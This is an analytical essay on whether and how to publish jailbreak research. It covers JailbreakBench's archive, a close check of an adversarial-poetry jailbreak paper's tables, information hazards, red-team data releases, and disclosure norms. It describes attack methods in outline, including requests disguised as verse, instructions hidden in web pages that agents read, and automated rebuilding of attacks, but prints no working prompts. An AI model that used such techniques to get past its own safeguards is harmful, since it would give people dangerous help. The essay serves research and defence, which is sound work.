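StrongREJECT provides requests and a judge, but not the new attack prompts researchers find. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench partly to archive these prompts. They complained that many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their prompts or code, or tested commercial models that kept changing. Websites where users had collected jailbreaks had also gone offline.

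For each archived attack, JailbreakBench provides the prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, along with the attack's settings and the number of queries it used. One entry contains a request for a phishing email, the prompt that worked, the resulting email and a note that the attack took five queries. The team also released 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, the code for five defences and a public leaderboard. The harmless requests help to catch defences that refuse everything. Anyone can download the material without applying for access.

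The archive is less useful for checking whether answers contain usable help, because the test software by default stops each answer after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 English words. That may be enough to see whether the model complied, but it could become clear only later in the answer whether a long set of instructions is useful or empty, as the Scots Gaelic case showed.

The team gave three reasons for releasing the prompts. The code for most of the attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts. Search engines already offered most of the information the prompts would extract. And developers could train models on the prompts to make them more resistant. The first reason would be weaker for a new attack, and the second for information that is hard to find. The third was an expectation based on earlier research, and the team didn't run such training themselves.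 Before publication, they shared the prompts and results with what they call leading AI companies, which they don't name.

Within two months, other researchers had built on the archived prompts, the judge's instructions or the list of requests. The team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 was also an early user of the benchmark.

### Running old prompts again

Outsiders can easily rerun an archived prompt on a different model, but the result can be misleading. One archived attack, a handwritten template from a jailbreak website, worked on 90% of the requests with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had blocked the template because it was so popular. If so, outsiders can learn little from its failure about how the GPT models would handle an unpublished attack.

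Publishing an attack's prompts can change its success rate. Chao and colleagues report that another attack's success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5% after they released its prompts, probably because of safety patches. The original rates were 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so the drop must have been on GPT-3.5. Anyone who tried to replicate the 47% afterwards would have failed, even if the original measurement was right.

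If an attack fails when rerun on a hosted model, the developer may have patched the model, the first success may have been luck, or the original judge may have been wrong. Archived answers help with the last possibility because readers can score them even if the model has changed. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy, but Chao and colleagues found that running some of them through a hosting company instead of locally changed the attack success rate by up to 3 percentage points.

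Outsiders can also use stored prompts to test defences, but the results can make a defence look stronger than it is. One archived attack had an 89% success rate on Vicuna. When Chao and colleagues put the same prompts through a defence that replaces about one word in 20 with a synonym, the rate fell to 2%. The prompts had not been written with this defence in mind, and an attacker who knew about it could look for prompts that still work after the substitutions. Chao and colleagues therefore treat success rates from replayed prompts as a lower bound. Their documentation lists relying only on stored prompts as an unsuitable use of the benchmark.

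A model trained on archived prompts may similarly learn to refuse only those texts and remain vulnerable to others. To find out whether the training worked, the developer needs separate attacks, like those OpenAI included in its test of GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for publishing every item

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues for releasing individual results across AI research, not just for jailbreaks. One of its examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

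A breakdown by skin type and sex reveals this, but only if somebody thinks to make one. If the result for every item is published, other researchers can look for patterns the original team never considered. Burnell and colleagues also describe an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses and ships but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source, so it would have failed on pictures without those clues.

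Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each test item, along with information about the items. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Preparing the data takes work that brings little credit, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws or publish follow-up findings first. Burnell and colleagues accept exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, but they don't discuss results that could help someone cause harm, so their proposal needs another exception before it can apply to jailbreaks. Publishing only the scores would preserve part of the benefit, but they note that outsiders can add their own categories later only if they can obtain the test data.

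*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and argues for mandatory releases in a common format. Researchers could then estimate each item's difficulty from many models' results on it. In jailbreak tests, this might help evaluators match the difficulty of, say, fraud and weapons requests, which they can't currently do.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for sharing test results in two files. The first records who ran a test, on which model, with which settings and with what overall result. The second, which is optional, can hold the prompt, answer and score for each item, so contributors can share the first file and withhold the second. By May 2026 the accompanying database contained more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

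The team used the second file to investigate why results differ when someone repeats a test. They reran three models on 14 ordinary benchmarks and compared the scores with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and slightly higher scores. On another, the two runs used different test items from the same dataset, even though they followed the same recipe. The total scores would have shown that the results differed without showing why. Blank answers could cause a worse error in a jailbreak test, because a search for refusal phrases would count each one as a successful attack.

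Putting results in a common format doesn't recover details that nobody recorded. On average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of results state the randomness setting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public results, many from the same database, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so outsiders had no other party's results to check them against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

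### When the authors choose the examples

A paper that prints a handful of examples gives readers less to check than a full release, and the examples can mislead as much as an average. If an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which ten contain dangerous help and 300 are absurd, researchers can make it look alarming by printing the five worst, while a company can make it look silly by printing five absurd ones, like the headline about the pizza-powered Tesla. Both sets are genuine, but readers can't learn from either how often such answers occur.

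The choice needn't be dishonest. Authors want examples that make their point clearly, and those are often unusual.

Authors can support a claim about frequency by printing a random sample and explaining how they drew it. Suppose they print 20 answers drawn at random from those the judge scored as successes, and a reader agrees with every score. If 14% of the answers were wrongly scored as successes, a sample of 20 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the reader can be fairly confident that the true share is below 14%. If the reader instead rejects six of the 20, the best estimate of the share is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the reported rate needs correcting.

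The authors should also sample the answers that the judge scored as failures. If an answer in the sample is too dangerous to print, the authors can leave a marked gap. Replacing it with a milder answer would make the attack look less harmful than it was.

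## An aggregate-only paper checked from its own tables

Some researchers publish none of their successful prompts, so readers can check only the tables. A well-known example is *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, a preprint that the Italian group Icaro Lab put online in November 2025. It reports that language models often answer harmful requests written as poems. The team published the success rates but withheld the poems. The figures below come from version 2 of the preprint.

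### The two tests

For the first test, the team wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each asked for help in one of four dangerous areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, manipulation of people, and AI systems escaping human control. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) quotes team member Federico Pierucci as saying that they had no specialist author and were perhaps "terrible poets". The team sent the poems to 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the answers were harmful.

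The second test used 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, 100 in each of 12 categories of harm. A language model turned every request into verse. Across the same 25 models, the ASR was 8% for the original prose and 43% for the verse. Three open-weight language models judged the answers, and people labelled a sample.

The paper gives a sanitized example in place of the 20 poems. It is six lines about a baker's oven and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. The example shows roughly how long a poem is and where the request appears, but readers can't test anything with it because a cake recipe is a harmless reply.

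### Adding up the tables

One table gives each model's attack success rate (ASR) over the 20 poems, and another gives each poem's ASR over the 25 models. Both tables describe the same 500 answers, so their averages should match, and both are exactly 62%, or 310 harmful answers. Every model's rate is a multiple of 5% and every poem's rate is a multiple of 4%, as expected with one answer per model-poem pair. The labels could still be wrong, but a dropped row or a typing error would probably have made the averages differ.

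The larger test's figures mostly pass the same check. The 25 model rates average 43.05% and the 12 category rates average 43.14%, both close to the reported 43.07%. But Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR of 0.60% in verse can't come from 1,200 answers, because seven harmful answers would give 0.58% and eight would give 0.67%. Some answers are probably missing from the calculation, but readers can't tell how many because the table gives percentages without counts.

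The rates for single models on the handwritten poems are imprecise because there are only 20 poems. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 10 of them harmfully, a rate of 50% with a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%. Eight other models have rates inside that range. GPT-5 nano answered none harmfully, but its true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

The team nevertheless concludes that smaller models resist poems better, citing failure rates of 10% (two poems) for GPT-5, 5% (one poem) for GPT-5 mini and 0% for GPT-5 nano. The order is the same on the 1,200 converted poems (6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%), so it is probably real for the GPT-5 family. But of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the smaller one (20 billion parameters) failed more often than the larger one (120 billion) in both tests, by 65% to 50% on the handwritten poems and by 23% to 9% on the converted ones.

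The overall 62% also comes from only 20 poems, whose individual rates range from 24% to 84%. Two poems on nearly the same nuclear topic scored 56% and 40%. An interval based on the differences between poems runs from about 54% to 70%, whereas treating all 500 answers as independent would give 58% to 66%. Even the wider interval assumes that nobody picked the poems for their results. A table caption calls them the "Top 20" manually curated prompts, so the team may have written more and kept the ones that worked best. In that case, 62% would be the success rate of its best poems. The tables don't show whether this happened.

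The handwritten poems did 19 points better than the converted ones, which led Pierucci to tell DW that humans are apparently still better than AI at writing poetry. But the two sets contain different requests. The seven handwritten poems on CBRN weapons average 53%, and the converted requests in the benchmark's weapons category average 45%, so the gap shrinks to about 7 points on roughly similar topics.

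### Where the text and the tables disagree

Anyone who compares the paper's text with its tables will find a series of mismatches.

| Claim in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| Claude models had an ASR of 45–55% | 45%, 35% and 10% |
| Gemini models reached 90–100% | 100%, 90% and 75% |
| 13 models were above 70% and five below 35% | 12 and four |
| The poem about stealing a model's weights succeeded 60% of the time | 76% |
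| MLCommons' own jailbreaks raised the ASR from about 10% to 20% | From 20% to 40% |
| Categories of harm kept their relative sensitivity in verse | Sexual content went from second-highest to lowest |

The 55% in the first row may be a misreading, because it is the share of *safe* answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these slips are small, they don't all exaggerate the danger, and none of them changes the 62% or the 43%. But they suggest that nobody checked the text against the tables before publication.

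The most widely repeated claim is harder to excuse. According to the abstract, verse raised the ASR to as much as 18 times the prose baseline, but the figure in the introduction is three times. The rise from 8.08% to 43.07% is a factor of 5.3. Only Qwen3-Max comes near 18, rising from 2.9% to 55.4%, mainly because its baseline is low. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, rose by slightly more percentage points, from 22.9% to 77.2%, but only by a factor of 3.4.

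Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, gives the average of 43% and adds that this was "up to 18 times higher" than in prose. A reader who divides 43% by 18 gets a baseline of about 2% instead of 8%.

In its conclusion, the team goes further and claims that a change of style can cut refusal rates by an order of magnitude, or tenfold. In the larger test, no model's share of safe answers fell by as much as a factor of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none of the 20 handwritten poems, but the results tables have no prose baseline for those requests, so readers can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

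Another error affects a question of policy. On the handwritten poems, the 13 proprietary models, whose weights the developer keeps private, have an average ASR of 49%, and the 12 open-weight models average 76%. Yet the team writes that average ASRs show no systematic advantage for proprietary models. The whole gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose six proprietary models average 17.5%. The other seven average 76%, the same as the open-weight models. The tables therefore still support the team's broader view that the developer matters more than whether the weights are public.

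The team also describes its human-labelled sample as 5% of the outputs. The sample has 600 answers, about 1% of the roughly 60,000 that the larger test alone produced (1,200 requests, in prose and in verse, for 25 models). A sample of 600 can still be useful. If it were random and people disagreed with the judges on 10% of it, the margin of error would be 2 or 3 percentage points. But an even split would leave 24 answers per model, too few to tell whether the judges were less accurate on some models than on others.

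### What no table can settle

Adding up a table's columns can't show whether a poem still contains the same request as the prose. Suppose the forbidden request is "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?" and the poem describes a white bird born from a page, then asks how it learned to fly. A model might explain folding or write about birds, and a judge who sees only a detailed answer could score either as a success. According to Landymore, Matteo Prandi, another member of the team, told *The Verge* that they should have called the prompts "adversarial riddles". If they are riddles, the model has to guess the request, and a reader needs both the poem and the answer to see whether it guessed right.

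The tables also can't show whether the answers were usable. The judges marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and counted tips and indirect methods that meaningfully support harm as unsafe. That label doesn't record whether the instructions were correct or complete. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe answer introduces a detailed description of how to produce weapons-grade plutonium but breaks off before the description begins. Landymore quotes the same opening as a model's reply to a poem. As the Scots Gaelic answers showed, an opening like this is weak evidence that a model gave usable instructions.

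The team argues that its labelling was conservative, so its rates are probably a lower bound. In the same passage, it warns that language-model judges tend to call too many answers harmful, which would push the rates up. Whether the rates are too high or too low depends on which kind of error was more common. The judges' error rates may also differ between prose and verse, as they can between models, and that alone would distort the measured gap between the two.

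### The argument over releasing the poems

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, objected within days in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. He noted that the team had withheld the poems for security reasons and wrote, "They should release their data." The passage he quotes from the paper counts eight poems on CBRN weapons and three on loss of control, but the table in version 2 lists seven and four, a discrepancy that anyone with the poems could quickly resolve.

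The team's stated reason for leaving out operational details was safety. Prandi told *The Verge*, again according to Landymore, that the poems were too dangerous to release, and also that they were something "almost everybody can do". These two statements sit awkwardly together. If almost anybody can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them protects the public only a little. It may still do some good, since a poem that has already worked on most of 25 models saves an attacker the trial and error. But it makes the paper much harder to check, because an outsider whose own poems fail can't tell whether the published rates are too high or the poems are simply worse. (The lab later offered controlled access.)

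On 7 December Schneier added a link to what he called a rebuttal of the paper, without saying whether he agreed with it. Commenters on his post had already pointed to a critique by the AI sceptic David Gerard, who dismissed the paper as marketing. Most of the paper's authors have ties to DEXAI, a company that sells services for ethical AI. Gerard also asked why the team had used chatbots at all. One commenter replied that automatic conversion shows how little effort the attack takes. That is a fair defence of using a model to write the poems, but not of using models to judge the answers. The commercial interest is a good reason to want somebody else to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

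### Later tests

The first academic follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, December 2025), critiques the study and proposes future experiments with Portuguese verse forms. Queiroz has no connection to the lab, but he ran no models and did not have the poems, so the paper is not the independent test in Portuguese that its title suggests. He objects that the team used language models both to write the 1,200 converted poems and to judge the answers, and that withholding the poems makes the work harder to validate. He calls the effect "robust" but says in the same sentence that it lacks independent replication, so his basis for the word is unclear.

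Version 2 has detailed results by model and by category of risk, which Queiroz also complains are missing. It doesn't show which model failed on which poem, because the two tables for the handwritten poems give only averages for each model and each poem. The team could publish those 500 individual labels without publishing any of the poems' text.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, May 2026) reported a real experiment, but not an independent one, since eight of the nine people who wrote it had also worked on the first paper. They used the same benchmark to test a single open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25. The ASR was 10.4% on 1,197 prose requests and 46.9% on 1,200 poems. Three language models judged the answers, and the team reports human validation of all of them, a much more thorough check than the first paper's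 1% sample. However, DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the poems and served as one of the three judges, the same circularity Queiroz had criticised.

In a smaller comparison in the same study, the team took 20 requests, each in a prose and a poetic version, and labelled one model's answers by hand. The model answered seven of the poems and six of the prose requests harmfully. These 20 pairs cover the same four dangers as the original handwritten poems, but the paper doesn't identify them as the same poems. If they are, the most carefully labelled comparison available found almost no effect of verse on this model. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect, and a result from one model can't be generalised to all 25. Still, a difference of one answer in 20, or five points, is much smaller than the 36-point gap in the larger set, and Sorokoletova and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.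 They used the pairs to calibrate their methods and report the result only in an appendix.

They also tested which features of a poem matter. Removing the rhyme from 30 successful poems led the model to refuse five of them, and adding rhyme to 30 refused prose requests produced seven harmful answers. But the team had to change other words to make those seven requests rhyme, and it concluded that the rhyme itself was not the cause. The poems in the larger set were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. These differences make it hard to attribute the attacks' success to poetic form alone.

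The team released no ready-made set of attacks, citing the risk of misuse. But the paper's appendix includes the team's instruction to the converting model, which was to preserve the intent of each request and to write a poem that seeks practical guidance. A request such as "Is folding paper aeroplanes a waste of paper?" could then become a poem asking how to fold one. If that happened often, some of the rise in ASR would come from asking for something different. Readers would need to see each original request with its poem to find out how often it happened.

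## When published detail helps attackers more than defenders

The poetry team kept its 20 handwritten poems private but revealed in its paper's title that poems can work as jailbreaks. An attacker might learn something useful from either the poems or the title. In *Information Hazards*, a survey of the harm that true information can do, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes such risks by what the reader learns. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out, and sometimes it is enough to know that a thing is possible. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many public ideas is especially dangerous, which can save attackers a long search.

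A jailbreak paper can create data, idea or attention hazards. Working prompts and accurate weapons procedures are data hazards. The claim that verse gets past refusals is an idea hazard, and withholding the poems used in the attack doesn't remove it. A table showing which known attack works best on which product is an attention hazard, even if it contains no prompts.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes instructions that can't work, such as GPT-4's empty answers to the Scots Gaelic request.

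Bostrom lists hazards but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of publication.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research does more for people who would misuse it or for people who would prevent the misuse. They consider only the effects on security. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. The table gives their main questions, with jailbreak examples added.

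| Question | Example that favours publishing | Example that favours withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Hobbyists already share similar prompts | Only a specialist team could have found it |
| Can attackers use it? | It requires expertise and costly hardware | Anyone can paste it into a chat window |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | The developer doesn't know about the weakness | The developer found it months ago |
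| Is there a good fix? | A filter can stop the whole class of attacks | The weakness comes from how the model works |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | One company updates one hosted model | Thousands of people run their own copies |

A publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a paper. Experts gain most from a new insight, since they can write the code themselves. Code is more useful to people with less skill, and a trained model is more useful to people who can't afford to train one. A prompt that works when pasted into a chat window helps almost anyone.

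Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision about publishing they would like the whole field to make. They reject the common arguments that a publication does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing or because similar work is already public. Their position counts against one of the JailbreakBench team's reasons for releasing its prompts, that the code for most of the attacks was already online. But nobody can reliably withdraw code once it is online, and another copy adds little beyond the attention it draws, so their objection is much stronger against a team that releases something new because a rival might do so next month.

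Fields also differ in how easily defenders can respond. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. Fixing it would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it tends to exploit social habits, whereas vendors can often patch software within weeks. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch will stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

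They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their conclusion doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a model, and a company that hosts the model can update it for all users at once. The company can't update copies that people have downloaded, so those are more like the locks.

### A rough inequality

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the scientific benefits of openness, which are central to the dispute over jailbreak papers. The following inequality adds one of them, the value of letting readers check the results. It is only an illustration, and neither paper proposes it. Publish a detail if

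$$V>p\times H\times T$$

Here $V$ is the detail's value for checking and defence. The added chance of misuse, $p$, is the chance in a given month that somebody uses the detail to do harm they would not otherwise have managed. $H$ is the harm from one such misuse, in the same units as $V$, and $T$ is the number of months the detail stays usable. Each term compares publishing the detail with the next less revealing option, such as a sanitized example instead of the real prompt.

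The table uses invented numbers and counts only the first five years.

| Detail | $p$ | $H$ | $T$ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked prompt whose close variants work for two more weeks | 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt that works on a downloadable model | 1% | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| The same prompt, if attackers already have an equally good model without safeguards | 0.01% | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
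| Accurate weapons procedure | 0.01% | 100,000 | 60 | 600 |

Suppose publishing each of these details is worth 5 units. The authors should then publish the blocked prompt and withhold the weapons procedure. They should publish the prompt for the downloadable model only if attackers already have an equally good alternative.

Nobody could estimate these quantities precisely, but sometimes a rough guess is enough. The decision about the weapons procedure would change only if its estimated harm were 120 times too high, and the decision about the blocked prompt would change only if its estimated harm were ten times too low.

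### A prompt that the developer has blocked

Once a developer has blocked a prompt on its hosted model, that exact text is nearly useless against that model. Variants may still work, since a filter can catch one wording and miss another, and another company's model may still accept the original. A single refusal may also be due to chance, so authors should repeat the prompt, test some rewordings and try other current models before treating the prompt as harmless.

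Publishing a prompt still has some value after the developer has blocked it. That developer has little more to learn from it, but other developers can use it to test their own filters, and readers can check that it asks for what the paper claims. The authors should also publish the original labels and any harmless answers, because the block prevents readers from repeating the original test.

### A prompt for a model that nobody can recall

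The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A prompt that works on one of those copies may keep working for as long as somebody runs that copy, which seems like a strong reason to withhold the prompt.

Someone who wants a harmful answer could skip the jailbreak and download Dolphin, the open-weight model without safety training that Souly and colleagues used. A published jailbreak prompt for another model of similar ability gives that person very little extra help. It helps more if it works on a much more capable model, or if it also works on hosted models.

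Attackers can't choose the model, however, when they target somebody else's system, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. If the agent uses an open-weight model, a published attack may keep working until the person who runs the agent installs a fix. The Gray Swan organisers published attacks that worked on Qwen but not on the closed commercial models. Anyone can rerun these attacks on an unchanged copy of Qwen, which is valuable for research, but the organisers' choice protected customers of the closed-model companies better than people whose agents run on Qwen.

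### An answer that outlasts the fix

No change to the model makes a published weapons procedure safe, and the possible harm is far greater than for most prompts.

Publishing the harmful instructions a model gave would help readers check the result less than it might seem, because few of them could tell whether the instructions were correct. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, where crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. The team wasn't sure that the workers knew enough to evaluate the replies, and suggested that specialist organisations could do this kind of testing. Specialists can examine an answer in private, and the paper can report their verdict with a score or a redacted extract.

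Publishing a model's full answer is more dangerous when the paper also reports that an expert confirmed it. Suppose an attack produces 20 different procedures, only one of which works. An attacker without training wouldn't know which to trust, but a paper that printed the right one and reported that a chemist had confirmed it would remove that uncertainty.

The case for withholding information is weaker when it is easy to find. If a procedure is already in an encyclopaedia, printing it again barely increases the chance of misuse, though it might draw attention to the procedure.

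### Anthropic's decision to publish

Ganguli and colleagues chose to publish their own attack data in 2022. Their company had paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The published dataset contains 38,961 attacks, both failed and successful, with each attacker's rating of their own success and an automated score for the model's replies. Before publishing it, the company removed conversations that seemed to contain personal details.

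In an appendix, the team listed its reasons for and against publishing the data. Publication would support a norm of openness and help other researchers build safety classifiers and study attacks. Many of them couldn't have afforded to collect the data themselves. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total to at least ten times that. A smaller dataset of the same kind, with about 5,000 conversations, had already proved useful.

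But somebody could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in products already in use. The offensive content might hurt readers, and the filter might have missed some personal details. The team also worried that people would pick out nasty examples and give Anthropic bad publicity. That would harm the company rather than the public, so it doesn't belong in the harm term of the inequality.

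The first danger was realistic. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a notoriously toxic forum. But this also showed that someone could build a hateful chatbot without Anthropic's data.

The decision to publish the transcripts looks reasonable. In a labelled sample, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and bullying, and readers need no technical training to judge answers on these. Readers also have reason to check the ratings. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. With the transcripts, readers can apply their own definition of success.

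Academic experts and representatives of three companies that used language models generally supported the release. Even so, the team said it had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum for such questions.

Other teams have since released attack texts, though not always as completely. The JailbreakBench team released its prompts and answers in 2024, the Gray Swan organisers released about 1% of their successful attacks, and OpenAI printed none of the prompts behind GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak results. These projects differ too much to establish a trend, but Ganguli and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as more capable systems produced more serious harms.

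### How many examples defenders need

The main security argument for publishing a prompt is that developers can use it to improve their defences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when a developer has seen only a few examples. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per kind, and the team used these to train a filter that screens users' messages.

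Averaged over three protected models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. The reduction was 93.6% for unseen, altered versions of the attacks. The filter refused harmless messages only slightly more often than before.

When the team trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. Adding the generated prompts reduced that to about 1.3%.

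These results are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas real attackers can adapt to the defence they face. The requests came from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates. No request appeared in both training and testing, but near-duplicates could have, so the filter may have learned to recognise some topics as well as the attacks. The researchers also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that a fast response may not be enough if a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

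Two newer papers also report filters that adapt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that leading filters can stop as few as 12% of jailbreaks that were absent from their training. Its own filter reached 100% after a median of two updates. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a filter on attacks from a generator that also keeps changing. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter tested, but the 5% it missed still matters when attackers can retry.

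If one example can be enough for defenders, helping them is a weak reason to publish hundreds of prompts. It is also a weak reason to publish even one prompt when a single company can fix the problem, since the company would learn just as much from a private message. *DARWIN* even trains its filter on attacks that it generates itself. Publication helps defenders more when researchers can't contact all of them, as with people who run their own copies of an open-weight model. It also lets outsiders test a company's claim that it has fixed a weakness.

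The method that Peng and colleagues used to train filters could also help attackers, because the prompts a model writes to train a filter are themselves potential attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability: knowledge intended for defence can serve attackers, or the reverse. Peng and colleagues released their whole benchmark, including the attacks.

### Whether withholding protects anyone

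Withholding something protects people only if attackers can't easily replace it. While OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, which would make partial publication futile. They did show that skilled outsiders could replace the model, but less skilled people could use the new version only because the students published it.

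The thousands of successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition suggest that prompts are easier to replace than models. Withholding details can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Withholding the poems similarly led to a headline about incantations too dangerous to release.

Code takes more work to replace, but automation has made this easier. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automatically rebuilt 30 published attacks, eight of them without the original code. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were, on average, close to the reported ones.

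Authors who describe a method fully therefore can't rely on missing code to keep it from attackers. Withholding the code may still slow some people down, because in a smaller comparison the rebuilt attacks did better when the authors' code was available. But it hinders honest readers more than attackers, because an attacker needs only a version that works often enough, while a reader checking a reported rate of 80% needs to reproduce the original test. If the rebuilt attack succeeds 60% of the time, the reader can't tell whether the reported rate was exaggerated or the new code is faulty.

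Once a full description is public, withholding the code offers limited protection and makes the work considerably harder to check. Researchers need to decide whether a method is too dangerous for attackers to have before they publish the description. Tools that automatically rebuild code from a description also widen the group of attackers whom publication helps, since people who can't program an attack may now be able to use a written account of it.

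There is still reason to withhold a model's harmful answers when publishing a description of the attack. The description doesn't contain the weapons procedure that the model gave in response, so an attacker who rebuilds the attack must run it on the model again to try to get one. If that still works, withholding the answer provides little protection by itself, and the method is the more urgent problem. But once the developer has fixed a hosted model, the attacker can no longer get the answer that way, while a published copy would remain available.

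## How computer security decides what to publish and when

Long before chatbots existed, computer security researchers who found a vulnerability already had to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it shouldn't, such as reveal another user's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

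Some people would report a flaw only to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and publish nothing, because publishing a flaw nobody else knows about mainly helps attackers. This argument assumes that attackers haven't found the flaw and that the vendor will fix it without outside pressure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has reason to doubt the second assumption. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came.

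Supporters of full disclosure would publish all the details of a flaw immediately. They argue that attackers may already know about it, and that users who hear of it can switch off the affected feature or stop using the product. Publicity also gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly. But attackers who didn't know about the flaw can use it until the vendor releases a fix.

Coordinated disclosure, which tells the vendor first and the public later, is the compromise between these positions. (Project Zero uses the term more narrowly, for the older practice of letting the vendor set the date.)

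The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, helped establish this compromise. It has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since its founding in 1988, as it recounts in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix. It posted the announcement on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers often published flaws themselves.

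In its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC argues against both setting a deadline shorter than 45 days and never publishing. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and announcing a flaw sooner may endanger the public if nobody is exploiting it yet. But people who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel forced to publish flaws themselves to make vendors act, and a coordinator that commits to a date gives them a reason to wait.

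### One flaw, from private report to working exploit

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made picture can take over a phone's photo app. The table shows how Project Zero's current rules would apply to this flaw, using invented dates for the vendor's actions.

| Day | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the vendor a private report, with code that triggers the flaw | Nothing |
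| 2 | The vendor acknowledges the report and starts work on a fix | Nothing |
| 7 | The researcher announces that a report exists | The vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline |
| 50 | The vendor releases the fix with an advisory | Which versions are vulnerable, how serious the flaw is and how to update |
| 80 | The researcher publishes the technical details and the triggering code | How the flaw works |
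| Later, or never | Somebody publishes a complete exploit | How to take over a phone that still lacks the update |

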